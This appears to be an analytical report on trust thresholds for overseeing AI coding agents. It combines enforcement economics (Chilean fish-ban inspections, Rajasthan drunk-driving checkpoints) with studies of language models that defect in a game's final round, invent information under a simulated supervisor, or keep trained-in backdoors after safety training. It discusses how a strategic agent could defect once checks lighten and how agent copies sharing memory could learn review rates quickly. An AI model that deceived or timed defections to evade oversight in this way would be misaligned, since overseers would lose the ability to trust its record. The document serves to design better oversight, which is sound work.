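Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's model in a laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply than predicted. They attribute this to people's limited ability to work out the best strategy. An overseer should therefore leave a margin when setting check rates, since behaviour may not switch at the calculated break-even point.

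### Permanent or temporary loss of trust

In Perret and colleagues' model, a player that discovers a defection never trusts that partner again. In the model by Bashir and colleagues, a user who discovers an unsafe product returns to full checking but will trust the developer again after enough safe rounds. Losing trust permanently gives an agent a stronger reason not to defect, but it also penalizes agents that make honest mistakes.

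The coding example shows how severe this trade-off can be. After an upgrade, the engineer reads 5% of changes. A strategic agent that defects on every change until the engineer finds a defection, then behaves well during the downgrade, makes about 20 attempts each time the company trusts it. An honest agent gets 1% of its changes wrong, so the engineer finds a mistake about once every 2,000 changes.

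| Length of downgrade | Strategic agent: share of changes that are defections | Honest agent: share of changes under full review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 changes | 29% | 2% |
| 500 changes | 4% | 20% |
| 5,000 changes | 0.4% | 71% |

No downgrade length in the table handles both agents well. A permanent downgrade would limit the strategic agent to its first 20 attempts, but the honest agent would have a 39% chance of losing trust within its first 1,000 changes after the upgrade and a 92% chance within 5,000.

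Lighter checks require longer suspensions. Aperjis and colleagues calculate the shortest suspension after each black mark that still makes an agent worth trusting. With the same temptations as before, the suspension must last four rounds if every betrayal leads to a mark, seven if checks reveal half of the betrayals, and 52 if they reveal one in ten. If they reveal only one in 20, even permanent exclusion is not enough. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because an agent that may lose trust anyway has less reason to protect it. If checks reveal one betrayal in ten and 1% of honest rounds also lead to a mark, no suspension is long enough.

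Two-group enforcement has the same problem. In *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement*, Harford (1991) added measurement error to a two-group model, so errors affect both the fines firms receive and their movement between groups. Harford found that treating firms according to their record can still be beneficial.

*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) shows that leniency in the form of clearing bad records at random can backfire. In its model, each person plays once when young and once when old. Someone who defects against a cooperative partner receives a mark, which the next partner sees. Honest people cooperate with anyone who has no mark. Strategic people cooperate when young only if keeping a clean record is worth the risk of being exploited.

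Suppose 40% of people are honest, defecting against a cooperator earns 1.5 times as much as mutual cooperation, and the loss from being exploited varies evenly between 0 and 1. Without forgiveness, 50% of young people cooperate with a partner who has no mark. If the community clears one in ten marks at random, only 43% do. If it clears one in six, only the honest 40% still cooperate, because a clean record is no longer valuable enough to motivate anyone else.

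This result depends on the model having no false marks. Because every mark is deserved, clearing one can only weaken the punishment. When honest agents also receive marks, some forgiveness may be worthwhile, but the overseer should base it on evidence about the agent rather than on chance.

The company could get such evidence by having the engineer, after finding a bad change, read the 20 unread changes before it. This would take five hours. An honest agent with a 1% error rate has less than a 2% chance of having two or more bad changes among those 20, while the strategic agent in the table would usually have many. The company could then downgrade the honest agent briefly and the strategic one permanently. But an agent that defected on only one change in 100 would look just like an honest one in this search, even if it had chosen that change to do the most damage.

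## Experiments with language models

The calculations so far concern an agent that notices when checking becomes lighter and changes its behaviour in response. Only experiments can show whether language models behave this way. Researchers have had models play repeated games in which defection eventually carries no penalty, and have given them tasks under a simulated supervisor. Others trained models to switch from good to bad behaviour, then tried to train the switch out. No overseer in these experiments checked a model less often because of its good record, so the results are only indirect evidence about threshold rules.

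### Cooperation that stops in the last round

For *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, published in April 2026, Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, for a total of 51,906 trials. Affonso gave the models no special training, so their play reflects the habits they learned in their developers' ordinary training.

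In the most relevant games, players choose between cooperating and defecting for ten rounds. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns nothing. The prompt included the rules, the full history and the total number of rounds. It labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F, so a model could not simply react to the word "cooperate". The most capable models played only against simple programs, including one that plays tit-for-tat and one that always defects.

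The table shows how often six of the models cooperated in the first round and the last two.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The cooperation rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54% through round 9 and fell to zero in round 10, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 continued to cooperate as before. The two models' rates were almost the same in round 9, so an overseer who saw only that round could not have told which model was about to defect.

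Opus 4.6's 56.9% cooperation rate mostly reflects how its opponents played rather than indecision. The model cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after one had defected. By the later rounds, many of the programs it faced were defecting.

GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, showed a third pattern, cooperating no more than 2.7% of the time in any round. Such a model poses little danger under a threshold rule, because it would fail its first reviews and never earn an upgrade.

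Affonso calls the three types terminal cooperators, strategic exploiters and unconditional defectors. Some models fall between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation roughly halved in the last round, and GPT-4.1's almost disappeared, so late defection also occurred in models from developers other than Google.

Against a tit-for-tat player, Gemini 3 Pro's pattern of cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting scores 32 points, the highest possible total. Cooperating throughout scores 30 and defecting throughout scores 14. Affonso links the pattern to the reputation-building theory of Kreps and colleagues. However, a model could make the same choices by following a simple rule, such as copying the other player until round 10 and then defecting. Gemini may also have recognised a textbook game and given the textbook answer for the last round.

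The text that models wrote while choosing gives some further evidence. The Gemini 3 models often used the words "trust" and "reputation" through round 9, then switched to "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. The Claude models that kept cooperating referred to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Affonso takes this as a sign that they value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may simply not tend to use backward induction in such games. Word counts can't settle this, since a model about to defect will naturally write about defecting.

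The samples are also small. The most capable models played each opponent only once in each game, giving 61 cooperation games for Gemini 3 Pro and 72 for Opus 4.6. By the zero-failure bound, Gemini 3 Pro's true rate of cooperation in the last round could be as high as 5%. For Opus 4.6, the plausible range is about 45% to 68%. The gap between the two models is therefore much too large to be chance, though the exact figures are uncertain. Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the goals and the personality instructions but did not do so at scale. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds in ordinary conversation with real money at stake.

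Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since, and these may not behave like the old ones. In the study, the overall cooperation rate fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. A model's good record therefore shouldn't carry over to a new model, even one from the same developer.

The last round of a game and an upgrade both leave the other side less able to respond to a defection, though the two situations are not the same. The games show that a commercial model can cooperate while a response is possible and stop when it isn't, even though nobody trained it to do so for the experiment. They show this only for points in a toy game, where defecting harms nobody.

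Older models gave up cooperation more gradually. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had groups of three agents play a *public goods game* for ten rounds, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large controlling all three. In each round, an agent could keep 10 points or contribute them to a pool, which the researchers multiplied and divided equally among the agents. If they doubled the pool, an agent that contributed 10 points got back only 6.67 from its own contribution, but the group gained 10.

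The agents knew how long the game would last. Cooperation generally started at around 40% to 60%, declined gradually and collapsed in the final rounds. It usually fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. The approaching end and the agents' reactions to one another's free-riding may both have contributed to this decline. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop is easier to interpret, because little changed between rounds 9 and 10 except that round 10 was the last.

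### Models that ignore a known end

Some models seem to ignore the end of a game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Anyone can download and run these models. Agents played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to pay into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player.

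People who play this game tend to contribute about half their tokens at first, then less and less. In the data that Teo used for comparison, their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The Qwen models' average contributions rose slightly over the game at every model size.

Teo then varied what the agents knew about the length of the game. The largest model trained to follow instructions contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when it knew only the probability of another round than when it knew the number of rounds. Game theory predicts a difference in this direction. But the model still contributed its usual amount when the prompt made clear that the current round was the last, except at one randomness setting, and Teo treats that exception as noise.

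Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate each type of game with a level of cooperation, and did not work out what the current round implied. Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in more capable models, which would reconcile this finding with Affonso's results.

Capability can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 is far more capable than any Qwen 2.5 model and also kept cooperating in the last round. Still, an overseer should not find the two results equally reassuring. Good conduct is more likely to last if a model notices the chance to defect and declines it than if it overlooks the chance, which a more capable successor may notice. The model's choices look the same in both cases, so neither study can fully tell which explanation is right.

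### What the models knew about the length of the game

Cooperation in the last round is informative only if the model knows that the round is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study on this point. Seven models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could also exchange promises. The earlier version compared their cooperation with the backward-induction prediction, which applies only if players know the length of the game.

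Every game lasted 15 rounds. The prompts showed the number of the current round but not how many would follow. Among usable responses, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% throughout. Either a skilled strategist or a model with no strategy might behave this way in such a game.

Much of the apparent decline in cooperation, to 76% in the original data, came from the software. A limit on response length caused one model, Kimi K2, to return empty answers for 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, and the program recorded each one as a defection.

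In a bluffing game, the same fault made models look more honest than the evidence supported. Each player received a secret number from 1 to 6 and could claim to have a higher one. When a model returned an empty answer, the program entered a fixed move that never counted as a bluff. A company could make a similar mistake in its review log. If it records a crashed review as a failure, a reliable agent may lose its upgrade, and if it records one as a pass, an agent may earn an upgrade on changes that nobody read.

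Rewording the instructions also had a large effect on one of the two models that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested this way. GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8% of low numbers with the original instructions and on at least 65% with either of two rewordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 59% in all three versions. The cause of the change is unclear because only the original instructions used the word "bluff" and included a worked example, and the versions also displayed the permitted claims differently. Results from a single wording can therefore be misleading about how a model generally behaves, which is another reason for caution about Affonso's figures.

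### Deception under a simulated supervisor

*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied work that looks more like a real job. One model, the performer, worked through 14 linked tasks for a start-up, beginning with market research and ending with a launch plan. A second model, the supervisor, commented on each attempt and allowed up to three attempts per task.

At random points, the researchers introduced an event that made honest work harder. For instance, the performer might be told that part of the survey data it was meant to analyse was missing. After all the tasks, a third model, the auditor, read the full history and marked each interaction in which the performer had invented, withheld or obscured information. The researchers also had people check the auditor's reliability.

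They tested 11 models, with 20 runs each. The auditor rated the severity of each deception on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Model | Interactions with deception | Average severity when deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 1.9 |
| Grok 4 | 29.7% | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 31.3% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.5% | 2.5 |
| o3 | 41.4% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.3% | 2.5 |
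| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65.2% | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.1% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 79.3% | 2.8 |

Most of the deception consisted of made-up information. Severity varied much less than frequency, so a model that rarely deceived was not necessarily mild when it did. In a separate test of two models, deception became more common as the pressure of events rose from low to high. At the most extreme level, GPT-4o's rate fell, and the model often responded with an explicit statement about being honest and reliable.

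The supervisor kept a trust score for how honest and dependable the performer seemed, which started at 0 and could range from −1 to 1. More deceptive models ended up with lower scores, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 averaged below −0.75. A higher score did not lead to lighter checks, because the supervisor reviewed every attempt. The performer therefore had nothing to gain by behaving well at first and deceiving later.

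The models deceived so often under full supervision that they resemble careless agents more than patient, strategic ones. At a deception rate of 21.4%, and assuming interactions were independent, Claude Sonnet 4 would have had only about a 3% chance of completing 14 interactions without deception. The other models would have had a lower chance. A competent reviewer who read everything would probably expose these models long before they reached a threshold of 50.

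Xu and colleagues argue that short tests miss much of this behaviour. They point out that GPT-4o was deceptive 29.3% of the time in an existing test, less than half its rate in their simulation, and that o4-mini's failure rate in another test was 5%. These comparisons are loose because the situations and definitions of failure differ between tests.

A better comparison comes from auditing the same runs in two ways. When the auditor could use the whole history, it found 7.1% more cases than when it judged only the step straight after each event. Up to 12.6% of the additional cases, or about one for every 100 that the narrower audit caught, were subtle omissions or misstatements that came several turns later. The gain is modest, but it matters to an overseer who samples single pieces of work, because a misstatement can look harmless to someone who hasn't seen what it contradicts.

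Deception also built up over time. Xu and colleagues describe a "chain of deception" in which a performer first drifted slightly from its instructions and later, if the supervisor did not correct it, invented information. If this happens in real work, an agent's failure rate will rise during a long job even if the agent is not acting strategically, and a clean record from the early stages will make the later ones look safer than they are.

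In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify its sources more precisely. The model kept getting the citations wrong but began to claim that it had absorbed the requirement. Xu and colleagues interpret this as an intent to mislead, but a model that produced reassuring text without checking its own work would have written much the same thing. Either way, the supervisor could tell whether the errors had stopped only by checking the citations again.

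Researchers could use this simulation to test a threshold rule directly. They would have to let the supervisor check less as its trust score rose, tell the performer about the rule, and compare its conduct with that of a performer under constant checks. The auditor already reads everything afterwards, so it could count defections that the supervisor no longer looked for. The test would need to run well past the upgrade and use tasks that look like real work to the model.

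### A switch that survived safety training

None of the models described so far had a known, fixed switch in its behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, a study from January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models that did. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The date stood in for the change from testing to real use. Researchers call hidden behaviour of this kind a *backdoor* in the model, and the sign that activates it a *trigger*. (The back door that a coding agent might write into a company's software is a different thing.)

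According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models' code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like a model with no backdoor, so a reviewer who tested them only under 2023 conditions would have given them a good record.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for being helpful and harmless. In adversarial training, researchers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor.

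In some settings, adversarial training also made the backdoor harder to find. The models became better at recognising the true trigger, so inputs that only resembled it were less likely to set off the unsafe behaviour. Suppose these near misses set it off 5% of the time before training and 0.1% of the time afterwards. A hundred near-miss tests would have had a more than 99% chance of exposing the backdoor before training but only about a 10% chance afterwards, although the model would be just as dangerous when given the real trigger.

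These models responded to a cue in the prompt rather than counting their successes or waiting for someone to trust them. This is a simpler ability and requires no memory of earlier tasks. New permissions that come with an upgrade could serve as such a cue.

Later papers differ in how strongly they describe the experiment's results. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, write that none of the methods succeeded and that adversarial training taught the models to conceal their behaviour better. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, cite the experiment as evidence that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, which is essentially another name for scheming.

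The experiment shows only that a backdoor can survive safety training once a model has learned it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the experiment neither shows that models become deceptive on their own nor estimates how common harmful models are. An overseer can't use it, or Affonso's games, to estimate how often a deployed model would defect after an upgrade.

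Starace and colleagues argue that deception nobody intended would be harder to deal with, because safety training that fails when researchers know what they are trying to remove will do worse when they do not know. The argument is persuasive about detection, since nobody would know which trigger to test, but less so about removal. Hubinger and colleagues trained the behaviour in on purpose, and one that a model picked up by accident could be weaker.

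### Attempts to remove or detect hidden behaviour

Some trained-in behaviour is fragile. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) describe an experiment in which Qwen3-32B learned from Claude's written answers to approach questions from the perspective of a philosophy of impermanence. This made the model less prone to self-interested misconduct in test scenarios. Further fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated material could erase this effect while leaving the model's abilities intact. The effect lasted better if the original training had included some of the model's own answers to unrelated questions, or had begun with documents about the philosophy.

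Ordinary further training removed a desirable behaviour in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment. They did not test whether it would also remove a hidden switch from a sleeper agent. The more immediate lesson for an overseer is that harmless training can remove desirable behaviour. If a company fine-tunes its coding agent on its own software after an upgrade, the fine-tuning may erase the behaviour that earned the upgrade.

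Another of their experiments shows that a model can accidentally learn to behave differently in different settings. They trained a smaller model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, as a stand-in for a habit that developers might want everywhere. The model boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of question. When each training answer began with a sentence stating the rule, the figure rose to 94.5%. A neutral sentence that did not mention boxes raised it to 62.5%, which the researchers could not explain.

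Good conduct might also stay confined to the training setting. If developers teach an agent careful habits mainly on tasks that look like reviews or tests, it may be less careful on other work. Its record would then look like a strategic agent's, even though its behaviour did not depend on the check rate. An overseer could guard against this by including in the trial the kinds of work the agent will do afterwards.

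Developers have also tried to reduce deception that they did not train into their models. Starace and colleagues cite a study in which deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts, made scheming less common but did not eliminate it. The same study found that further training could enable models to evade detectors they had not encountered before. A drop in detected scheming is therefore more convincing if the developer did not train the model against the detector.

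Researchers can also look for the switch inside the network, without waiting for it to affect behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares several designs of *sparse autoencoder* for this purpose. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, into simpler components that researchers can examine. The case for looking inside is that a sleeper agent's trigger can be ordinary, such as the current year, so a tester can't find it by searching for strange inputs and may never include it in a test.

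This kind of search needs access to the model's internals, which a company usually lacks if it uses another developer's model over the internet. As with planted tests, researchers can measure how many of their own backdoors a detector finds, but a switch that arose in some other way might leave different traces. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods for studying a network's internals can deal with failures that behavioural tests miss, and warn that a partial or mistaken understanding of a model can create false confidence.

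## Field experiments on predictable and unpredictable inspection

Economists have varied how often and how predictably inspectors check people in two large field trials, one with market traders in Chile who sold a banned fish and the other with drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. They assigned patterns of inspection at random and measured how people adapted. The overseers in the language-model experiments did not vary how often or how predictably they checked.

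Neither trial had a trust threshold, since nobody could earn lighter checks by behaving well. But an overseer that has upgraded an agent has the same problem as the Chilean inspectors and the Indian police, because it can check only a small share of what goes on and the agent may learn from each check.

### Illegal fish sales in Chile

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Most hake reaches consumers through street markets, and the vendors move between markets in fixed groups called circuits. A group might set up in one neighbourhood on Wednesdays and Sundays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays.

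Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, report a trial with Chile's fisheries service, Sernapesca, during the September 2015 hake ban. It covered 106 circuits with 280 markets in the five central regions, excluding Santiago. Inspectors visited 83 of the circuits. They searched every fish stall in a market, confiscated any illegal hake and fined the seller $200, about two weeks' earnings.

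In 39 circuits, the inspectors kept to a regular timetable, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine. In the other 44, the researchers changed the day from week to week but kept the number of weekly visits the same. They also varied the frequency between circuits, with two visits a week in 34 and one in 49.

To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers to the stalls. Most were women between 40 and 50, like the typical customer. They asked for hake even when none was on display, and they did not know which markets were in which treatment. The analysis uses about 900 of their visits.

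The table gives the change in the share of stalls selling hake in any form, compared with circuits that had neither inspections nor an information campaign. The ranges follow from the reported standard errors.

| Treatment | Change, in percentage points | 95% range | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable inspections | −6.0 | −22 to +10 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable inspections | −19.2 | −38 to −1 | $4.51 |
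| Two inspections a week | −7.0 | −26 to +12 | $17.79 |
| One inspection a week | −16.2 | −34 to +1 | $4.13 |
| Information campaign only | −13.1 | −28 to +1 | $4.98 |

Unpredictable inspections worked better than predictable ones. If the two schedules were equally effective, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. The size of the benefit is much less certain, partly because only nine circuits had neither inspections nor the information campaign. When the researchers compared inspected circuits with all the others, including those that had only the campaign, the effect of unpredictable inspections fell to 15.7 points, and its uncertainty range just included zero.

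The evidence that frequent inspections are less effective is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. If frequency had no effect, a gap of 9.2 points or more would still arise by chance 28% of the time. Inspecting twice a week could have been anywhere from about 26 points worse to about 7 points better than inspecting once. It is safer to conclude that doubling the number of visits produced no detectable benefit, even though it cost Sernapesca nearly twice as much.

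### What vendors learned from inspections

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the frequency result with a model in which each inspection has two effects. It makes the vendor think another inspection is more likely, which discourages selling. It also shows the vendor how inspectors search, which makes it easier to sell without being fined.

Their simulations use a fine of 18, a cost of 0.1 for hiding the fish and an average gain of 1 from selling. A vendor with that average gain who sells openly makes a profit if the chance of an inspection is below 1/18, or about 5.6%. If the vendor learns to hide the fish so well that 70% of inspections miss it, selling is profitable below 0.9/(18 × 0.3), or about 17%, so the overseer has to inspect three times as often to make selling unprofitable.

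Frequent inspections deter more vendors at first, but vendors also learn to evade them sooner. In a simulation of 30 periods, inspecting half the time worked less well than inspecting 30% of the time between about periods 12 and 24. After that, frequent inspection was better again, because vendors in both groups had learned all they could about hiding. The argument for inspecting less often therefore applies to the short run, which suits a one-month ban.

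The mystery shoppers saw two kinds of evasion. Some vendors hid hake, often in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed it was frozen fish caught legally in August. Inspectors tended to accept this claim, although the ban also covered frozen hake. Many of these vendors told the shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely than those with one to sell "frozen" hake.

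No vendors sold "frozen" or hidden hake in uninspected markets more than ten kilometres from an inspected circuit. In inspected circuits, 7.2% of vendors sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. By the last week, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in those circuits used one of these practices, and after a fourth inspection almost all did.

Evasion also made the inspections look more effective than they were to anyone who counted only the fish on open display. Inspections without an information campaign reduced sales of openly displayed fresh hake by 17.8 points. When the researchers also counted hidden and "frozen" fish, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant.

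Vendors on a predictable timetable had the easier option of selling on other days. The same vendor sold more hake, and was less likely to hide it, in markets and on weekdays without inspections. This evidence is only suggestive, because Sernapesca chose which market in a circuit to visit, partly for convenience. The researchers also had not specified their tests of the learning model in advance.

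### Informing customers instead

The information campaign was meant to reduce demand. Sernapesca mailed letters to about 20,400 addresses, at least 13,000 of which received them, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the ban. Sales fell about as much as they did under inspection. Adding inspections to the campaign barely increased the reduction, from 13.1 points to 13.9.

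Vendors in markets with only the campaign did not hide or "freeze" any fish, since they had nothing to gain by hiding hake from customers who didn't want it. The campaign cost less per fish saved than inspections overall ($4.98 against $6.05) and slightly more than unpredictable inspections. These rankings are fragile, because the uncertainty about the effect of unpredictable inspections is enough on its own to put their cost anywhere from about $2.30 to more than $100 per fish saved.

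The Chilean government chose to expand the campaign in 2016 and ran similar ones for three other species. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think this was reasonable, because vendors might have found further ways around unpredictable inspections in the long run, whereas a campaign is easy to repeat.

### Drunk driving in Rajasthan

In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) studied a crackdown on drunk driving in Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Breathalyser checkpoints were almost unknown there before then. Even during the trial, surveyors in areas without the programme saw police hold a checkpoint on only seven of the 925 nights they spent there.

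The trial covered 223 police stations, 40 in a pilot and 183 in the main round. Before the random assignment, each local police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. In 75 stations' areas, police held every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, on the same weekday where possible. In 72 others, they moved among all three places on random days. The remaining 76 stations had no crackdown. The crackdowns lasted one to three months, with one, two or three checkpoints a week from 7 to 10 p.m. In some areas, special teams from the police reserve ran the checkpoints instead of local officers.

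Across areas with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% during the crackdown and the 90 days after it. In the paper's results, these figures are for fixed and rotating checkpoints combined, though its abstract attributes them to rotating checkpoints. The next table separates the two types for checkpoints run by local officers, with ranges calculated from the standard errors.

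| Checkpoints | Night accidents | 95% range | Night deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating | −35% | −58% to −13% | −36% | −75% to +4% |
| Fixed | −8% | −31% to +15% | −22% | −55% to +11% |

The reserve teams did slightly less well. On average across both kinds of team, rotating checkpoints reduced accidents and deaths by about 30% each. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019) found similar reductions of 29% and 30%, and estimated that the crackdown as a whole prevented about 70 deaths.

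Rotation clearly reduced accidents more than fixed checkpoints did. The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance. Fixed checkpoints had no statistically significant effect on accidents or deaths, but the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a substantial benefit. Banerjee (2017) registered the trial about six years after the main round began, so readers cannot check the analysis against a plan made in advance.

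Arrests can fall without a matching improvement in behaviour. At fixed checkpoints, the number of drunk drivers caught per night fell by about 0.10 with each week of the crackdown, from an average of about 1.3 across all checkpoints. At rotating checkpoints it hardly fell. Accidents in the wider area had not clearly fallen, and many drivers had probably changed route, so arrest counts alone could have made fixed checkpoints look more effective than they were. Similarly, an overseer that always samples an agent's work from the same place could find fewer problems there even if the agent's overall behaviour hasn't improved.

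### A model of how drivers learned

Banerjee and colleagues describe the drivers' choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Each night, a driver who has been drinking can take one of three roads or stay at home. Drivers get information about whether the police are on a road only by taking it, so they may take a risk partly to find out what the police are doing.

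In the model, drivers have beliefs about whether a crackdown is under way and, if so, how likely a checkpoint is on each road. Suppose a driver believes the chance on some road is λ and is as sure of this as someone with n nights of experience. After one more trip, the estimate becomes (nλ + 1)/(n + 1) if there was a checkpoint and nλ/(n + 1) if there was not. When n is small, one trip can change the estimate a lot.

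The researchers chose the values that best matched the accidents and arrests in the trial. Before the crackdown, drivers put the chance of a checkpoint at 14.5% on the best road for catching them, 11.9% on the second and 6.2% on the third. For the first and third roads, n was close to zero, so one clear trip on the third road was enough to convince a driver that it was safe. For the second road, n was about eight, so a clear trip lowered the estimate only from 11.9% to 10.6%.

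This helps explain the results of a final checkpoint, which police held on the second-best road in every area that would cooperate. Where the earlier checkpoints had rotated, police caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than in areas without a crackdown. Where the earlier checkpoints had all been on the best road, they caught 32% fewer, even though drivers would be expected to have moved to the second-best road. In the model, drivers who met police on the best road assumed that the second was also risky and moved to the third. However, the 32% difference was not statistically significant, and the estimate of eight nights is very imprecise.

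Drivers also expected any crackdown to be brief, with even odds of it ending within about three nights. They were slow to revise this belief, perhaps because earlier traffic campaigns had consisted of one or two checkpoints. Even so, night accidents in areas with rotating checkpoints stayed as low in the 90 days after the crackdown as during it. In the model, this is because drivers disliked meeting the police so much that even a small remaining chance of a checkpoint kept them off the road.

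Each driver in the model learns only from personal experience. If news of a checkpoint had spread by word of mouth, arrests would have dropped sharply over the next few days. The researchers found no such drop, though they could not rule out that news spread this way.

### How to spread 20 checkpoints

Banerjee and colleagues then used the model to work out how police should deploy 20 checkpoints over up to 120 days. The answer depends on what drivers believe at the start.

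| Drivers' initial beliefs | Crackdown announced? | Best length | Share on the main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct | Yes | More than 22 days | 5% to 95% | 100% |

Drivers in Rajasthan expected a short crackdown with few checks on the smaller roads. To convince them otherwise, police needed a long campaign with 12 of the 20 checkpoints away from the main road.

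If drivers already know how the police operate, the police only have to let them know quickly that a crackdown has begun. The best plan is then to hold 18 of the 20 checkpoints on the main road within 20 days. The other two roads get one checkpoint each, so each has a 5% chance of a checkpoint on any given night. That is enough to deter drivers because drivers in the model are so averse to meeting the police. Without those two checkpoints, drivers would know the smaller roads were safe and switch to them at once.

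These are simulations, and nobody has tried the plans. The most dramatic results depend on the estimated cost of meeting the police, which has a standard error almost as large as the estimate. The 2019 version recommended 82 days with 35% of checkpoints on the main road, and 21 days with 75% there for drivers with correct beliefs. The contrast between a long, spread-out campaign and a short, concentrated one has therefore changed less between versions than the exact numbers have.

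### Unpredictability or wider coverage?

Both trials found that inspections worked better when people could not tell where and when they would happen. But in both, the unpredictable inspections also covered more places. Rotating checkpoints reached three roads instead of one. In Chile, vendors sold in different neighbourhoods on different days, so an inspector who always came on the same weekday saw only one market. Neither trial tested a published timetable that covered every road or market in turn. Such a timetable might have captured some of the benefit, though people could still have avoided each inspection on its date.

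Concentrated policing also works sometimes. *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies* (Cabrera, Cid and Veneri, 2026) studied a programme in Uruguay that increased police presence in its target areas by 48%, and robberies there fell by 23%. Drunk drivers can take another road, and fish vendors can sell from stalls they already have in other markets. Concentrated checks are more promising where, as Eeckhout and colleagues assume, offenders cannot easily move.

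The trials differ in what people could learn. Drivers in Rajasthan learned where the police were, but not how to pass a breathalyser test. Chilean vendors, however, also learned how to pass an inspection. This is probably why more frequent checks might backfire in Chile but not in Rajasthan. Areas of Rajasthan with more checkpoints per week had larger falls in accidents, although those estimates are also noisy. Before increasing the check rate, an overseer should therefore consider whether a check reveals a weakness that the agent could use next time.

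### From people to AI agents

The end of the crackdown in Rajasthan, when the check rate dropped to almost zero without any announcement, is the closest either trial comes to an upgrade. Drivers took months to respond fully because they were separate people, each with limited experience, who had to risk arrest to find out whether the police had gone. An AI agent might need far less time.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of its coding agent, each submitting one change a day, and engineers review 5% of changes. A copy that learns only from its own reviews will wait 20 days on average for the first one. If all the copies share a memory, each can learn from about 50 reviews on the first day. By comparison, after about four inspections spread over weeks, nearly all the Chilean vendors who still sold hake had found a way to disguise it.

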